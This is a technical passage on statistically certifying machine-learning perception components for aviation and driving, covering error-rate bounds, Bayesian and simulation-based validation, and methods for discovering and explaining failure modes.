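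For 95 percent confidence, the exact method requires these numbers of independent trials:

| Errors found | Limit of 10% | Limit of 2×10⁻⁴ | Limit of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 15,000 | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 46 | 23,700 | 4.7 billion |
| 4 | 89 | 45,800 | 9.2 billion |

The limit of 2×10⁻⁴ applies to unconfirmed signs in the aircraft braking system, where each trial is a whole encounter with a sign. At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters take 7,500 flights.

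As the table shows, a network can make some errors and still pass the test. If it misses four signs in 100 images, the bound on its error rate is 8.9 percent, which is within the 10 percent limit. With five misses, the bound is 10.2 percent and the network fails.

The main benefit of a larger test is that a good model is less likely to fail it by chance. A network with a true miss rate of 5 percent passes the 100-image test only 44 percent of the time. With 500 images the team can allow 38 misses, and the same network passes more than 99 percent of the time. Good models are especially likely to fail tests that allow no errors. A component that fails half as often as the braking system's limit permits still has a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 15,000 encounters.

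The team has to fix the number of trials and the permitted number of errors in advance. Suppose it plans to pass the component after 15,000 encounters without a failure, but sees one failure and extends the test to 23,700, hoping to see no more. Either rule would be valid alone, but allowing the extension after a failure gives a component whose error rate is exactly at the limit a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. Betschinske and colleagues describe sequential tests, which avoid this problem by setting the stopping points for every possible number of failures beforehand.

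A confidence of 95 percent means that a system worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 95 percent probability of meeting the limit. If a developer submitted only models worse than the limit, every pass would be a mistake. To calculate the probability for a particular model, an assessor has to start from some belief about it before the test.

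### Why general bounds are looser

Pai uses another formula to decide how many images the sign detector needs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

$$\Pr\left(|R - \hat{R}| > \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2\eta\epsilon^2}$$

Here *R* is the true error rate, *R̂* the measured rate, *η* the number of independent samples and *ε* the tolerance. Pai sets the tolerance at 0.012, half the gap between the 10 percent required in testing and the 12.4 percent that the safety objective allows, and accepts a 0.1 percent chance that the measured and true rates differ by more than that. This requires 26,393 test images.

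The exact method needs about 6,500 images. With that many images and a measured miss rate of 10 percent, the 99.9 percent upper confidence bound is 11.2 percent. If the team let the bound rise to 12.4 percent, it would need about 1,750 images, or about 550 at 95 percent confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. It allows for results as variable as coin tosses, although errors that occur 10 percent of the time vary much less. Pai's version also allows for a measured rate that is too high, which doesn't endanger safety. Pai calls the figure a pessimistic worst case and suggests that other methods would give smaller samples. The difference is much larger for rare errors, because the sample required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of 1/*ε*. To show a rate below 2×10⁻⁴ from a test without errors,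 even a one-sided version needs 37 million trials, compared with 15,000 for the exact method.

Both methods require the model to be fixed before anyone looks at its results on the data. Training data don't meet this requirement, because the training procedure chose the model for doing well on them. Learning theory deals with this by proving a bound that holds for every model the procedure could have chosen. In the simplest version, the 2 in Hoeffding's formula becomes 2*N*, where *N* is the number of possible models.

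A neural network with one million 32-bit parameters can take *N* = 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> forms, and the natural logarithm of *N* is about 22 million. Pai's tolerance of 0.012 would then require 77 billion training images. With 30,000 images, the formula guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 19 above the training error rate, which is worthless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

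Sharper bounds account for which networks the procedure is likely to choose, but for large networks they are often still too loose to support a safety claim. Pai suggests using the formula to set the size of both the training and test sets, but for training data it would need this much larger version. The assessor can avoid the problem by using a certification set, because the network's size doesn't affect the exact bound. The advantage shrinks if developers use the same set repeatedly to choose among models.

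### Nine flights

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a certification set for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The study comes from Xwing, whose earlier certification framework called for such a set. Other software uses the detected runway corners to calculate the aircraft's position, and the aircraft also has satellite navigation and radio guidance. The example safety assessment rates a missed runway as a major failure and limits its probability to 10⁻⁴ per approach.

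Durand and colleagues trained the network on 23,442 real images from 45 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones, and used 4,067 images from ten more flights for validation. The certification set contains 3,488 real images from nine flights. These come from separate landings, as Xwing's framework requires. But the team trains on every runway where it expects the aircraft to operate, which it calls "healthy" overfitting, so the certification set tests new flights to familiar runways.

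If all 3,488 images were independent and the network got every one right, the 95 percent bound on its error rate would be 0.086 percent. But consecutive images resemble one another here too. If the images from each flight were so alike that the network got either all of them right or all of them wrong, the set would contain only nine independent trials. The bound with no errors would then be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/9} \approx 0.28$$

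or 28 percent, more than 300 times as high.

The images count as somewhere between nine and 3,488 independent ones. Survey statisticians estimate such numbers with a rule of thumb, dividing the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors within a group. Here *m* is about 388. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,488 images count as about 88 independent ones, and the bound on the error rate is about 3.3 percent. With a correlation of 0.01, they count as about 720, and the bound is 0.42 percent. Even a weak correlation removes most of the evidence, and adding more images from the same nine flights hardly helps.

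The limit in this example is per approach, so it is natural to count approaches. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week, so at one approach per flight, its fleet could have recorded that many in about a year and a half. The approaches would not be fully independent, since many would end at the same few airports, and someone would have to check the network's output on all of them. Still, an airline could feasibly collect enough data for a limit of 10⁻⁴, whereas a limit of 10⁻⁹ would take more than 140,000 years at 400 approaches a week.

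### Searching a simulator for failures

Durand and colleagues estimated the failure probability using Bayesian safety validation, a method for searching simulated conditions, rather than the certification images. The method comes from *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, by Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023). The search varies the aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of descent. For each combination it tries, a flight simulator draws the image, and the network either finds the runway or misses it.

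Running every combination would take too long, so the method fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untried points and how uncertain each prediction is. In every iteration it selects three new points to simulate:

- one where the surrogate is very uncertain
- one near the predicted border between success and failure
- one from the predicted failure region, with a preference for conditions that are common in use

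The method then updates the surrogate with the three results and repeats the process. At the end, the surrogate predicts success or failure at 250,000 points on a grid. The estimated failure probability is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

where *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is how likely the conditions *x*<sub>i</sub> are in use, and *g*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure there and 0 otherwise.

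This is a form of importance sampling, in which testers oversample the conditions where they expect failures and then weight each result to correct for this. In Moss and colleagues' runway study, 571 of 999 simulated images produced a failure, but most of the failures occurred in unusual conditions, and the weighted estimate of the failure probability was 5.8×10⁻³. At that rate, 999 images drawn at random from the expected conditions would have produced about six failures. Moss and colleagues also tried the method on three artificial problems with known answers, and after 999 runs its estimates were within 1 percent of the true probability.

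Durand and colleagues report the same estimate, 5.8×10⁻³, which is 58 times their limit. They say they stopped the search early, after 33 iterations, to illustrate what an applicant could do about a model that misses its target. At three points per iteration, that is 99 simulated images, whereas Moss and colleagues got the same estimate from 999 images over 333 iterations.

The two papers also assume different operating conditions. Both give shorter distances more weight, but the spread is 1 nautical mile in Moss and colleagues' paper and 1.5 in the other. A hypothetical detector that failed whenever the runway was more than 3 nautical miles away would have a failure probability of 0.26 percent with the first spread and 3.8 percent with the second. It would be a remarkable coincidence for both papers' estimates to be 5.8×10⁻³, so the figure is better taken as an illustration of the method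 than as a measurement of the detector. Moss and colleagues warn that the estimate depends largely on the assumed conditions, and recommend learning these from flight data.

The comparison with the limit is also weak because the estimate is the probability of missing the runway in one image, whereas the limit applies to a whole approach. The same mismatch arose with the taxiway signs.

The method also gives no confidence bound in this case, because the estimate adds up the surrogate's predictions. If the search never visits a small region where the network fails, the surrogate may count that region as a success. Moss and colleagues tested the search on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. With only the step that refines borders, the estimate was off by 94 percent. With all three steps, it was off by 4 percent. Two dimensions are easy to explore, but adding weather, time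 of day and the aircraft's roll angle creates many more regions where the search could miss a failure.

Finally, the simulator has to be realistic. Moss and colleagues suggest checking this by flying some of the safe test points and comparing the results with the simulator's. For road tests, which use real driving instead of a simulator, Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had used importance sampling to shorten the test distance. A route has so many features that nobody has a good model of how often each combination occurs.

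### Events that happen more often

A team can also study a more frequent event that precedes the dangerous one. For example, an emergency braking system brakes needlessly only after it has wrongly predicted a collision, and most wrong predictions do not lead to braking. Betschinske and colleagues describe calculating the rate of needless braking as the rate of wrong predictions times the share of them that cause braking. The team bounds each factor separately. If each bound has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, the product of the two bounds holds with at least 95 percent confidence.

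Suppose the limit is one needless stop per million kilometres (the numbers are invented). Showing directly that the system meets this limit takes 3 million kilometres of driving without a needless stop. If the team already knows that at most one wrong prediction in 1,000 leads to braking, it only has to show that wrong predictions occur less than once per 1,000 kilometres, and 3,700 kilometres without a wrong prediction would be enough.

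The saving depends on where that earlier knowledge comes from. To establish that at most one in 1,000 wrong predictions leads to braking, the team needs about 3,700 wrong predictions, none of which led to braking. If wrong predictions occur once per 1,000 kilometres, collecting them takes 3.7 million kilometres of driving, more than the direct test. The method therefore helps only if the team can get wrong predictions from another source, for example by replaying recordings from an older vehicle through the new software. The team then has to show that wrong predictions on the old recordings resemble those the new vehicle will produce. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to do that when the share that leads to braking depends on the system.

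Extreme value analysis also uses near misses. Analysts record how close each situation came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to estimate how often collisions occur. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies of ordinary driving in which this gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from far less driving than a direct test would need, but the results depended on how closeness was measured. The method also assumes that danger builds up gradually, so that near misses help predict collisions. That is plausible for following distances, but less so for a network that detects a pedestrian confidently in one setting and not at all in another.

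### Starting from a belief

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, a probability distribution for what the assessor believed before the test. The prior strongly affects the result when failures are rare. With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, a test without failures has to be as long as under the rule of three. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that many statisticians consider uninformative, the 3 becomes 1.9, so the assessor needs about a third less data solely because of the choice of prior. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to derive a better one from experience with earlier systems.

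Zhao and colleagues take a more cautious approach called conservative Bayesian inference. They think an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution for the error rate, but may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the rate is below *ε*". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the test.

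For a claim that the failure rate is at most *p*, after *n* miles without a failure, the lowest possible confidence is

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where *θ* is the prior confidence that the rate is below *ε*, a stricter target than *p*. In the worst case, the assessor's belief in success is concentrated exactly at *ε* and all the doubt just above *p*, where the system is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one.

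Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that an automated car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. Their stricter target is a hundredth of that rate. For 95 percent confidence, the required distances without a death are:

| Method | Miles |
|---|---|
| Classical test | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the target | 69 million |
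| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence in the target | 476 million |

According to the formula, the conservative method needs less driving than the classical one only if the prior confidence is above about 50 percent. At 95 percent it needs no driving, because the assessor already has the required confidence. The amount of driving therefore depends heavily on the prior, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong confidence could come from a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. A neural network without such a backup offers much weaker grounds for a prior of 90 percent.

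After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles of driving to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, even with 90 percent prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. No amount of driving without deaths can support a claim stricter than the target *ε*, because the assessor began with no belief about lower rates.

Retraining the model creates a further problem because the old test results are for a different model. Zhao and colleagues consider a new version after the old one has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99 percent confident of this, it needs about 19 million miles, and if 80 percent confident, about 170 million. This is more than the original version needed, because the assessor no longer has a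 direct belief about the new version's safety and relies instead on a doubtful comparison with the old one.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when a log counts failures without giving their type, even cautious ways of using it can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In its example, a monitor made 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. If the log gives only the total of four failures, the assessor has to guess how many were misses.

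Bishop and colleagues propose collecting the safety evidence during use. A manufacturer starts with a few vehicles, for which it can predict a short period of safe operation with reasonable confidence, and deploys more as experience accumulates. The small initial fleet keeps the early risk low, but the public bears some of that risk before anyone has shown that the vehicles meet the final target.

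### Rates that testing cannot reach

The best-known argument about the limits of testing is older than these systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure and an observer who knows nothing else about it. If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without a failure is

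$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but together they must still run for a billion hours.

However, targets near 10⁻⁹ failures per hour are not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, if one critical system fails at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the overall risk is higher.

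They also examine whether other evidence can make up for a shortage of test data. A good record with a development method helps only a little. If all ten systems built with a method met their targets, an observer who knows nothing else should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Programs written by different teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for every team. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but they think it still falls well short of the strictest requirements.

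Finding and fixing failures has diminishing returns too. In one set of test records, the average time between failures rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much total testing, because the frequent faults appear first and the remaining ones are rare.

This arithmetic also applies to learned models, and three decades of cheaper computing have only partly solved the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, conclude that the basic message of their earlier argument still holds. They accept that simulation permits far more testing than before, but point out that doubt then remains about the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, beyond which no claim is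 possible, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

In image recognition, people usually draw the labels that determine whether an output is correct. If labellers overlook one sign in 1,000, they will sometimes overlook the same faint sign as the network, and the test will count the miss as correct. Checking every disagreement between the network and the labels won't find these cases, because the two agree. A team that wants to demonstrate an error rate of 10⁻⁴ therefore needs labels with a lower error rate than that, at least for the signs that are hard to see.

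A simulator that produces 1,000 perfectly labeled images a second would take 35 days to produce three billion, but testing on them would miss failures caused by anything the simulator cannot draw. Suppose that one real approach in a million involves something like this, such as an unusual reflection from a wet runway. If the network fails every time this happens, its true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the limit of 10⁻⁹, even if it makes no errors on the three billion simulated images.

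## How are errors on the certification set sorted into failure modes?

A model's errors often concentrate in particular groups of inputs, and the average error rate hides this. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain.

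The network's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Because 80 percent of the collapsed lungs had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on treated patients, but the untreated patients are the ones who could die if the system misses them.

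Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, where the data contain unlabelled subsets and the model does badly on some of them. In another of their examples, a network found 98.1 percent of 643 hip fractures but only 91.1 percent of the 81 cervical ones, which are in the neck of the thigh bone. By these figures, cervical fractures were 13 percent of the total but about seven of the twelve that the network missed.

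*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, warns that such failures still often emerge only when someone breaks the results down by tumour grade, treatment, scanner and similar features. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the groups that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have on file.

### Eleven images

A team with a list of errors can turn it into a list of failure modes in eight steps:

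1. Collect the errors, along with any near misses.
2. Check the labels.
3. Record the operating conditions of every image in the set.
4. Compare error rates across those conditions.
5. Group the errors that the conditions don't explain.
6. Describe each group in words and check the description.
7. Propose a cause.
8. Link the failure mode to a hazard.

Suppose an assessor tests a sign detector like the one for taxiways on 600 images, each from a different encounter with a sign. The numbers in this example are invented. The network reports a sign when its confidence is at least 0.5. It misses nine signs and detects two others with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. These two near misses don't count towards the error rate, but they provide extra clues when errors are few.

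| Image | Result | Weather | Distance | Time | What an inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed | Fog | 14–16 m | Morning | Faint sign |
| 2 | Missed | Fog | 14–16 m | Dusk | Faint sign |
| 3 | Missed | Fog | 14–16 m | Morning | Faint sign |
| 4 | Missed | Fog | 14–16 m | Dawn | Faint sign |
| 5 | Near miss | Fog | 14–16 m | Afternoon | Faint sign |
| 6 | Missed | Fair | 10–12 m | Morning | Tall grass over part of the sign |
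| 7 | Missed | Fair | 12–14 m | Afternoon | Tall grass over part of the sign |
| 8 | Missed | Rain | 10–12 m | Afternoon | Tall grass over part of the sign |
| 9 | Near miss | Fair | 12–14 m | Dusk | Tall grass over part of the sign |
| 10 | Missed | Snow | 12–14 m | Morning | No sign, only a builder's notice |
| 11 | Missed | Fair | 14–16 m | Afternoon | Nothing unusual |

A good model may make too few errors on ordinary images to sort into failure modes. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow a remedy from software testing, where a good test case is one likely to expose a defect. The testing team picks a type of defect, such as sensitivity to noise or a missing combination of conditions, and adds images chosen to expose it. The new images are useful if the model's score falls. In their trials, a stop-sign recogniser and a network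 that finds railway tracks both scored worse on the enlarged test sets. These images help to find failure modes, but counting them as ordinary images would distort the average error rate.

### Errors in the labels

In image 10, a labeller mistakenly drew a box around a builder's notice, and the network correctly did not detect it. Removing that image leaves eight misses among 599 signs, or 1.3 percent.

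Wrong labels can also affect a whole group and look like a failure mode. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a public collection of bone and joint X-rays that labels each case as normal or abnormal. A radiologist reviewed it and found that the labels marked 92 percent of fractures as abnormal, but only 60 percent of cases of degenerative joint disease. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease. The disease is subtle on an X-ray, but the network had also learned from labels that often missed it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave minor findings out of their reports, which would make the labels least reliable for those findings.

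Rechecking labels can bias the error rate. If the team rechecks only the images that count as errors, corrections can only lower the rate. The team should also recheck a random sample of the images that count as correct, ideally using inspectors who don't know the network's output. The authority also needs a record of every change. Gariel and colleagues kept one for their aircraft detector. Their software placed the first boxes using radar and the position reports that aircraft broadcast, and people then refined them by hand.

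### Comparing recorded conditions

To compare error rates, the team needs the conditions of all 599 images, not just the eight misses. Much of this information is easy to save during a flight but hard to recover later. Gariel and colleagues recorded the time of day, the distance to the other aircraft, its callsign (which reveals its type), and the position and orientation of their own aircraft. They could work out where the sun was relative to the camera from the time and the orientation. People could add the weather and the kind of background afterwards.

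In the example, the network misses 4 of the 40 signs that are in fog and 14 to 16 metres away. It misses none of the 80 closer signs in fog, and 1 of the 160 signs at the same distance in other weather. The problem is therefore the combination of fog and distance, which has a miss rate of 10 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for all other images. A team that looked only at weather would have found a miss rate of 3.3 percent in fog (4 of 120) and might have blamed fog in general.

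The conditions that Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues listed for their sign classifier combine in 1,296 ways, so 600 images are too few to check them all. But there are only 166 pairs of conditions, such as fog and dusk. Each image covers 15 pairs, so there are about 54 images per pair on average. Sahu and Carlan use a measure of this kind, k-projection coverage, which is based on whether a test set contains the combinations of *k* conditions at a time. It can also be used to find images to add, though one of their examples is sunshine with snow and a rainbow, and they recommend filtering the suggestions by how likely each scene is.

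Software can search the combinations. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, describes a tool called SliceTeller that looks for patterns in the recorded conditions and the model's predictions. In the example, such a search would find fog at 14 to 16 metres, which accounts for 7 percent of the images and half of the misses. The more combinations a search covers, the more will look bad by chance, so the team has to test for that separately.

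Conditions also tend to occur together. If fog is common at only one of the airports, a weakness in fog will look like a weakness at that airport. Comparing one feature at a time could therefore attribute errors to the wrong feature, so *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of networks that classify regions of mammograms, analysed several features at once. The network was more likely to miss an abnormality when there was architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern, even after the researchers allowed for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with misses, although density did affect false alarms.

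### Grouping the errors that remain

The recorded conditions explain images 1 to 5. In images 6 to 9, grass covers the sign, but nobody recorded that, so comparing recorded conditions could not have revealed it. An inspector can spot the grass in so few images, but researchers use slice discovery when there are thousands of errors or when the common feature is subtle, as in some X-rays. A slice is a subset of the data that shares a feature, and slice discovery algorithms search for slices with many errors without anyone naming the feature first.

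These algorithms rely on an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a network computes from an image. The numbers serve as coordinates, and images that the network treats as similar lie close together. The algorithms look for regions with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version, using a standard clustering method to split the collapsed lungs into groups. It nearly recovered the radiologist's discovery, since 17 percent of the patients in the group with the most errors had drains, compared with 84 percent in the group with the fewest. But on the bone and joint X-rays, the method didn't separate the subsets they already knew about.

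Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, moves a soft-edged window through the model's embedding until it covers the region with the highest average loss. The window has a minimum size so it can't shrink onto a single error.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot. The method compresses the model's embedding to two coordinates, because clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions, and adds the model's confidence as a third. It then fits bell-shaped clusters and ranks them by error rate times number of errors. In the sign example, a cluster of the 40 distant signs in fog, four of them missed, would score 0.10 × 4 = 0.40. It would rank above a cluster of 24 signs behind grass, three of them missed, which would score 0.125 × 3 = 0.375.

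Domino, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, uses an outside model, such as CLIP, that has learned to place images and sentences in one embedding, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". For each image *i*, it takes the embedding *z*<sub>i</sub>, the correct label *y*<sub>i</sub> and the tested model's prediction *ŷ*<sub>i</sub>. It then chooses groups *S*<sub>j</sub> that make the following quantity as large as possible:

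$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The first two factors favor groups of images that look alike. The other two favor groups with the same kind of error, such as signs that the model missed. The number *γ* sets the balance between appearance and error. When *γ* is zero, the algorithm ignores errors, and when it is very high, the algorithm ignores what the images look like.

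Domino also names its groups. It averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average embedding for the class (here, all signs). It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding is closest to the result. If the group consists of signs behind grass, the result should be close to the embedding of "grass".

Researchers disagree about whether to use the tested model's own embedding or an outside one. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore variations that don't matter to its task, such as differences between scanners. If those variations cause the errors, the network's embedding may no longer contain them, and clustering won't find them. On photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that embeddings from the tested models performed nearly 15 percentage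 points worse than outside ones. The gap was much smaller when the model relied on a misleading clue such as a chest drain, presumably because a model has to represent a clue to use it. But outside embeddings also miss some variations. CLIP, for example, learned mostly from ordinary photographs and captions, and few captions mention scanner settings.

### How often the algorithms succeed

Testing these algorithms is difficult because nobody knows all the weaknesses of a real model. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore created weaknesses on purpose. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, a subgroup was rare in the training data; in others, it had many wrong labels, or a misleading clue usually accompanied the right answer. Domino found the weak group in 36 percent of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs,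 the first name it chose for the group was right in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the kind of weakness.

Plumb and colleagues first used artificial images of coloured shapes, so that they could know every weakness. They trained 100 networks to say whether an image contained a square, and deliberately mislabelled the training images in one to three subgroups, such as images with both a square and a circle. The networks learned to misclassify these subgroups and were about 99 percent accurate on everything else. Each algorithm could propose ten groups of images. It was credited with finding a weakness if its proposals together covered at least 80 percent of the mislabelled subgroup, counting only proposals in which at least 80 percent of the images came from that subgroup.

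They repeated the test with photographs of everyday scenes and lowered both thresholds to 50 percent, but every algorithm still found far fewer weaknesses, as the table shows. All did worse when a model had several weaknesses, and they often merged two into one group. Most had more trouble with narrow weaknesses, such as elephants with people, than with broad ones, such as zebras in general. It isn't known whether weaknesses planted with wrong labels resemble those that arise naturally.

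An algorithm only outputs groups of images, and a person has to work out what the images in each group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this. They gave 15 computer science students 12 groups of 20 photographs each. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors. The students, who weren't told which was which, described where they thought the model did badly.

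The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for that kind of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Method | Embedding | Weaknesses found, artificial images (Plumb and colleagues) | Weaknesses found, photographs (Plumb and colleagues) | Correct descriptions (Johnson and colleagues) |
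|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Specially trained robust model | 43% | 9% | Not tested |
| Spotlight | Tested model | 79% | 14% | Not tested |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | Tested model, in two dimensions | 88% | 48% | 49% |
| Random errors | None | Not tested | Not tested | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than a random group of errors. PlaneSpot had found the most planted weaknesses in both of Plumb and colleagues' experiments, but the people who used it were wrong about half the time. Johnson and colleagues' study was small and used CLIP to find the matching photographs, which may have favoured Domino because Domino also relies on CLIP. Still, the results are a good reason to treat an algorithm's groups as suggestions.

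### Why a convincing description can be wrong

When a student's description seemed to fit, matching at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60 percent of the time, about the same as for all the groups from the two algorithms (61 percent). Three students saw each group, and for three quarters of the groups, at least one of them gave a different description from the others.

Plumb and colleagues explain how a group of similar errors can mislead. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of zebras photographed with people. An algorithm that looks for errors may return only the 10 percent the model misses, and anyone who sees that group would think the model always fails on zebras with people.

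The remedy is to count the successes as well. In the sign example, the team has described images 6 to 9 as signs partly covered by tall grass. Those four images alone can't show whether grass makes a miss more likely, so the team has to find every image in the set that fits the description. If there are 24, the miss rate behind grass is 3 in 24, or 12.5 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for the other signs. If there are 240, the miss rate is 1.25 percent, slightly below the average, and grass doesn't explain the misses.

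Some newer methods include this check. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, 2025) describes a system for networks that locate objects. The system generates explicit hypotheses about where a network fails and tests each one statistically. It also counts errors for each object rather than each image, which matters for signs because one image may show two signs and the network may miss only one.

Other methods start from sentences. *CASPER* describes one called LADDER, which retrieves sentences about features that contribute to a model's errors, then collects images without those features as a possible weak group. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, a retrieved sentence might mention a chest drain, and LADDER would collect the X-rays that don't show one.

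A language model that accepts images can also write a group's description. Johnson and colleagues cited evidence that the models of that time often produced nonsense. Today's models write far better descriptions, but a model that sees only the errors has no more information than the students had. The problem of the zebras therefore remains, and the model's description needs the same count.

Image 11 fits neither group. The team should leave it as a single unexplained error, because inventing a category for it would make the list look complete without adding any knowledge.

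### From a description to a cause

A description of a failure mode shows when the network fails, but not why. The errors on distant signs in fog could have two causes. The images may contain too little information for anyone to read the sign, or the network may have seen too few such images in training. Asking people to read the four missed signs would help the team tell which cause applies. If people can read them easily, the images contain enough information, and too few training images is the more likely cause.

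For the grass, the developers might discover that they collected all their training images in winter, when the grass was short. That is a plausible cause, and they could test it by digitally adding grass to images that the network gets right. If the network then misses the signs, the grass is probably responsible, rather than something else about those corners of the airport. The added grass must look realistic, because a crude edit might confuse the network for other reasons.

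Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer, can also suggest failure modes. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, made heat maps for the images on which its network did worst and found that the network had relied on the structures around the heart, not on the heart itself. This suggests that the network had learned the wrong clue, but heat maps of the errors alone can't establish that, because the network may rely on the same structures when it is right. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that inspecting heat maps takes a lot of time and invites confirmation bias, since people tend to see the explanation they expected.

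*CB-SLICE* (2026) makes the causes of errors easier to trace by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named features and then works out its answer from them alone. For a sign, the features might be its colour, its shape and the writing on it. If the model gets the colour wrong in fog, the fault is in that feature. If it gets every feature right and still gives the wrong answer, the sign may have a combination of features that was rare in training. These two faults need different repairs. The method requires a model trained in this way, so an assessor can't simply apply it to an ordinary finished network.

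### Linking failure modes to hazards

Engineers have long used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to list how each part of a system can fail, what would cause the failure, how it would affect the system and what could prevent it. A valve, for example, may stick open or stick shut, with very different results. Space engineers have also adapted the method. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European body for space standards, classifies failure modes for machine learning and includes an example of an FMEA table.

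*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a chain of causes that can be recorded in such a table. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, leaves the model with an insufficiency, such as poor generalisation. The insufficiency leads to an error only when a triggering condition occurs, such as fog. If the rest of the system doesn't correct the error, the system may do something unsafe. Measures can break the chain by removing the cause during design or by catching the error during operation.

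Burton uses a pedestrian detector as an example. In one row of the table, which covers both missed pedestrians and false alarms, Burton lists poor generalisation as the insufficiency and an incomplete task specification as its cause. During design, the developers balance the training set and measure success by how well it covers the operating conditions. During operation, the system compares the detector's output with other sensors, and the measure is diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that the comparison catches.

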